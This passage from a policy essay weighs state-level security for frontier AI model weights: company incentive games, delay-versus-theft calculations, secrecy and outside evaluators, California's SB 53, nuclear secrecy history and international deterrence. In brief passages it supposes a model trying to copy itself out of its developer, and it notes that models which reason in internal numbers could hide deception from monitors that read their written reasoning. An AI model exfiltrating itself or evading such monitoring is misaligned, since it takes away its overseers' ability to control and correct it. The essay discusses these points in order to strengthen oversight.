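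Some security measures also improve safety. A model that tried to copy itself out of the company would face the same limits on outgoing data as a spy, and Thiergart and colleagues say the defenses against the two overlap substantially. SL5 would probably slow safety research a good deal, but for a model that could automate AI research, that delay seems less dangerous than losing the model.

### Why a company that acts alone loses ground

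Aschenbrenner and Nevo both warn that a developer that adopts strong security will fall behind its competitors if they don't do the same. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons". He thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

In this example with invented numbers, two companies have equally good models. Protection always prevents theft and costs each company $1 billion. A company that adopts it alone also loses $3 billion of business to the other. If a company stays unprotected, the country's expected loss from theft is $4 billion, including $0.5 billion for the company itself.

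| Who protects its weights | Company A | Company B | Total cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Loses $0.5 billion | Loses $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Only A | Loses $4 billion | Gains $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Both | Loses $1 billion | Loses $1 billion | $2 billion |

Each company does better without protection whatever the other does, although the country would save $6 billion if both adopted it. A rule that binds both companies removes the $3 billion penalty for adopting protection first.

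The rule still leaves each company $0.5 billion worse off than if neither had acted, so both would have reason to lobby against it. If theft cost each company $1.5 billion instead of $0.5 billion, they would face a true prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from the rule but neither would protect itself without it.

AI companies have said similar things about slowing development in general. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers increasingly felt they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. This fits the second version of the example better than the first, though it doesn't prove that they would welcome a rule on weight security.

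The table leaves out another weakness of acting alone. If only company A protects its model, a thief can steal company B's equally good one, and the country gains very little from A's effort. Ladish pointed out that attackers got at the plans for the American F-35 fighter through the less secure companies on the project. Requiring all companies to protect their models therefore makes each company's protection more useful, as well as less harmful to its competitive position.

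Other dangerous industries already have common security requirements. RAND studied the rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others, and found that the bodies that set them did so because they thought market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards. The rules used rewards and penalties to change each company's incentives.

AI companies would need inspectors too. A company can't easily see how secure its competitors are, so it might suspect them of cutting corners and start doing the same.

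Public money could help solve the part of the problem that a rule doesn't. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that a single company can't justify commercially. In the first version of the example, paying each company $0.5 billion would leave neither worse off than before the rule, and the country would still be much better off.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes requiring every developer to secure its internal models well enough to stop OC4 operations, which is roughly SL4, with the American government providing expertise and money. Starting with internal models makes commercial sense because customers don't need access to them.

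A foreign competitor could still gain ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described fears among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A common rule's effect on the American lead depends on how much it slows research and how much theft it prevents.

### When the protection is worth the delay

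The earlier test of Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown can be put in a general form. If protection slows research by a fraction s, and a theft would cost the developer G months of lead, the protection preserves more of the lead over a year than it uses up if

(p₀ − p₁) × G > 12 × s

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of theft without the protection, and p₁ is the yearly chance with it. The table gives results for leads of four and seven months, which are based on measured gaps between closed and open models. These results are illustrative because nobody knows the real slowdown.

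| Slowdown | Lead lost in a year | Cut in yearly theft risk needed with a 4-month lead | Cut needed with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 months | 15 percentage points | About 9 points |
| 20 percent | 2.4 months | 60 points | About 34 points |

A 5 percent slowdown is fairly easy to justify. In the earlier invented example of repeated attacks, SL4 cut the chance of theft by 31 percentage points if a state made five attempts. If all five came in one year, SL4 would be worth a 5 percent slowdown with either lead. It would not be worth a 20 percent slowdown, though it would come close with a seven-month lead. If the state made only one attempt, SL4 would cut the chance of theft by 8 points, which falls just short of justifying even a 5 percent slowdown with a seven-month lead.

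Even without any theft, a 20 percent slowdown would use up a four-month lead in 20 months, while a 5 percent slowdown would take more than six years.

The calculation may also overstate the loss from theft. A rival with few chips might catch up by stealing a model and then fall behind again because it couldn't train a successor as quickly. G would then be smaller than the full lead, and the protection would have to prevent more theft to be worthwhile.

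The formula leaves out both the money spent on protection and any harm a thief does with the model. Suppose a month of lead is worth $2 billion to the country, the lead is four months, and protection costs $1 billion a year on top of a 5 percent slowdown. The total cost is $2.2 billion a year, and protection has to cut the chance of theft by about 28 percentage points instead of 15. If the thief would also do $10 billion of damage by misusing the model, a cut of about 12 points is enough. For a model that could help with a new biological weapon or a secret way to break encryption, the harm from misuse could easily outweigh everything else.

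The formula also assumes that the rival keeps its current pace. If the rival slowed by the same amount, the developer would lose no ground, and by this measure almost any reduction in the risk of theft would be worthwhile. Chinese companies have little reason to slow down for weight security, at least while Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others publish the weights of leading models.

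## Whether protection breeds harmful secrecy

Developers bear most of the cost in money and delay. Secrecy can hurt everyone else, because people outside the companies need to know what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Those who worry that state-level protection would cause harmful secrecy expect five things to happen in turn:

1. To protect weights from states, developers introduce security clearances and divide knowledge into compartments.
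2. These restrictions spread from weights to research results and incidents.
3. Outsiders learn less, and so do employees who might have objected.
4. Power gathers in the few companies and agencies that still know what is happening.
5. Rival states also see less and assume the worst.

### How restrictions spread

Clearances and compartments are nearly certain at SL5, because the draft standard requires them. Arnold, who has also written against excessive secrecy, wants federal clearances for everyone who works on high-risk models, which would change who can work on those models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a clearance. SL4 would disrupt far fewer people than SL5.

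Companies already restrict much more than weights. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the break-in from outside. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

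According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The company's reported statements don't describe what the three researchers did, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Even if all three broke the rules, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less to outsiders.

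OpenAI did this with security at or just below SL3, so state-level protection can't be the cause. Much of the secrecy at AI companies is commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what outside evaluators publish to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. But state-level protection would give them another reason for silence, and outsiders would find it harder to argue with because few people can contest a claim that publishing something would help a foreign spy.

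Security will sometimes be a valid reason for secrecy. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Former employees also complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Compartmentalizing access is a sensible response, and it would restrict far more than model weights.

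Compartments would also make it less likely that bad news gets out. Suppose each employee who knows about a serious problem has a 1 percent chance of telling someone outside. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 87 percent. If compartments reduce that number to ten, the chance falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but the public does rely on employees who speak up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources about the widening gap between AI's power and human control over it.

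### Who gains from secrecy

Critics of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, fear that it would harm democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a system strong enough to dominate other countries would also let the few people who controlled it dominate their own. They argue that this would make a coup far more likely, and that a fast, secret project would leave little time for political oversight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

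No public evidence suggests that any model of 2026 gives its owner that kind of power, but a milder version of the problem already exists. In August, the White House finished its framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but showed it only to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Companies that already work closely with security agencies are likely to see such rules first, and classifying the best models would strengthen that advantage.

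### Secret weights and public results

A developer can secure its weights and still tell the public what its models can do, how they performed in tests and what went wrong, which is the best reply to the worry about secrecy. AI Frontiers calls for stronger protection of internal models and also for more disclosure about them, since the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers for themselves.

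How well this works depends on the information:

| Information | Would publishing it help a thief? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, they are what the thief wants | Very few people |
| Results of capability tests | Slightly, by showing which model is worth stealing | The public and governments |
| Accounts of incidents | Only if they reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed | The public, after a delay if necessary |
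| Details of the defenses | Yes | Inspectors and evaluators, in confidence |
| Training methods and architecture | Yes, a rival could copy them | Evaluators, when the methods affect safety |

Anthropic's partly redacted August risk report roughly follows this division. The public learned the main conclusion, that Anthropic couldn't reliably stop advanced state attackers, but not how to beat the defenses. Readers have to trust that the redacted caveats are no worse than the published conclusion suggests, unless an independent reviewer has read them.

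### What evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. To fill the resulting gap, Anthropic now uses evaluators, who see much more than the public does and then publish their conclusions.

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would give outsiders this access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon said his company would do the same. Published test scores aren't enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

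Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, noting that in many cases OpenAI must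 approve each member of the team.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they can use | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it considers too sensitive, too valuable or too hard to provide |
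| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what they tell it |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The arrangement with METR shows that outsiders can examine a company closely without taking its weights away. But Anthropic will give other evaluators less freedom at first, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish. One of these is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

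SL4 wouldn't have to change evaluators' access much, since they can question a model and read internal documents without touching the files that hold the weights. At SL5, they would need the same vetting as employees and would have to work inside the isolated network. If the government did the vetting, it could keep out evaluators it disliked. A developer building an SL5 site should therefore arrange access for evaluators before the site opens.

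Evaluators also depend on developers to invite them back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that their fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

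### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of the reply a legal requirement. Large frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

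The rules on incidents are much weaker. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model to use for spying might have nothing to report under that definition.

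SB 53 also protects some safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities or the right people inside the company, but not if they go to journalists or outside evaluators. So California has made it easier for developers to keep weights secret while publishing safety plans, but has done much less to make incidents public. Requiring developers to tell the government about every known theft of frontier weights, whether or not it caused harm, would close the largest gap without helping thieves.

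### When the secret is also the safety evidence

The reply is weaker for algorithmic insights. A developer that wants to keep its training methods from a rival has to limit what researchers publish and whom they talk to. But some of those methods are also evidence about how safe a model is.

Anthropic, for example, refuses to show METR its model architecture by default. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. Architecture can affect how easily a model can be monitored. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words, which monitors can read for signs of deception. A developer might gain performance by letting a model reason in internal numbers instead, but that would make monitoring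 much harder. The public would have good reason to know about this design choice, even though it would also be a valuable trade secret.

Korbak had spent months warning that developers were losing this ability to monitor AI agents. He and Mikita Balesni, another researcher OpenAI fired, led an influential paper on the subject, and all three had worked toward a common standard across companies. Strict compartments would make such cooperation difficult, because a researcher would need permission to tell a competitor's staff how a model reasons. Companies could agree to exempt safety findings, but they would still argue about findings that also reveal how to train a better model.

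Protecting weights at SL4 and insights at a lower level would avoid much of this harm but leave the insights easier to steal. The choice is harder at SL5, because a developer close to automating AI research would have insights that a rival would want almost as much as the weights.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear secrecy is the best-known attempt to guard a dangerous technology while telling the public something about it. Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) describes how officials and scientists argued over that balance from the beginning. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, which gave the public a general account of how the bomb was made and also set the limits of what scientists could discuss.

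A year later, Congress created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered information about nuclear weapons and their materials, no matter who had produced it. This probably made it harder for countries without good spies to get that information. It came too late to stop the Soviet Union, whose agents had already obtained detailed designs. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists talked across compartments more freely than elsewhere in the project. That freedom helped them solve problems quickly, but it also helped Fuchs gather secrets.

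Secrecy also hid things that had little to do with building a bomb. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. A 1947 official memo ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Employees who objected to the project's aims also had trouble getting a hearing. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on public terms. Truman probably did not see the petition before the bombing, and when Szilard asked to publish it afterwards, the army classified it.

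These cases are good evidence that officials will use security rules to hide embarrassing facts. They are weaker evidence about the effects of protecting model weights, because a weapon design is knowledge that scientists elsewhere can rediscover, while a model's weights are a particular set of files. A rule covering only those files has a clear boundary, but a rule covering "everything that could help build powerful AI" would be as hard to contain as the nuclear rules were. Arnold's proposal to classify the methods for building high-risk models is therefore much closer to the nuclear precedent than SL4 is.

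AI companies also sell most of their models, so millions of customers can find faults that a weapons laboratory could have hidden. Models used only inside a company don't get this scrutiny. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes researchers who say developers have often not put safeguards on the models they use themselves.

### What rival states can see

A nuclear test is hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days. A new AI model leaves no such trace, so a rival that has no information from inside the company that built it may have to guess how capable the model is.

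Hendrycks and colleagues think state-level protection is dangerous as well as expensive. They expect rival powers to deter each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate its rivals, the rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Each country would therefore have a reason not to try. This deterrence works only if rivals can see and reach each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that neither could feel safe in striking first.

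They want developers to defend weights against terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle, but not against the most capable states. They argue that trying to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away foreign researchers and raise the risk of escalation. This amounts to arguing for something near SL3, even for models far stronger than those of 2026.

A rival doesn't have to copy the weights to understand a project, which weakens their argument. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. A developer could also publish test results, though a suspicious rival would trust them less than its own spies. State-level protection would interfere more with covert sabotage than with a rival's ability to understand the project, since many of the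 measures that stop an intruder from copying a model also stop one from corrupting it. A rival that could no longer sabotage a project covertly might cut the power or bomb the building.

Katzke and Futerman argue that any country racing to superintelligence faces a dilemma. If espionage works, its rivals keep up by stealing its work, and if it doesn't, they may attack before the project is finished. This is a serious objection to treating SL5 as a way to win such a race. It is a weak objection to SL4 for today's models, because no country would plausibly go to war over a lead of a few months in hacking or programming.

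Easy theft can itself speed up a race. It leaves the developer less time for safety work and lets the rival start its own research from a better position. Theft might calm a rival that feared falling hopelessly behind, but by narrowing the gap it also gives each side more reason to fear slowing down.

More visibility doesn't always help either. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model in which teams cut safety to finish first, and found that knowing more about each other's progress could increase the danger. A team that knows a competitor is just behind has reason to hurry. Seeing a rival's project helps most when both sides want to slow down and each needs proof that the other is slowing down too.

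Katzke and Futerman illustrate that situation with a simple game. If both states hold back, each scores 10, and if both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should hold back too if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is more than about 11 percent, so proof of restraint wouldn't have to be very good. But the result depends on the game's low payoff for winning alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other's restraint. Secrecy would then do more damage, because mild suspicion could be enough to start a race.

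Inspections could provide some of the missing confidence, but inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having a trusted AI system examine a site and report only whether the site is breaking the agreed rules, though they admit the idea is speculative.

Strong weight security could make inspections easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if a model's weights can't leave a data center, inspectors can monitor how a country uses the model by watching that one site. If copies were scattered around the world, inspectors couldn't tell how most of them were being used. Thiergart, now a leading advocate of SL5, has worked on both security and verification. An SL5 site designed for inspection would alarm a rival much less than one built only to keep everyone out.
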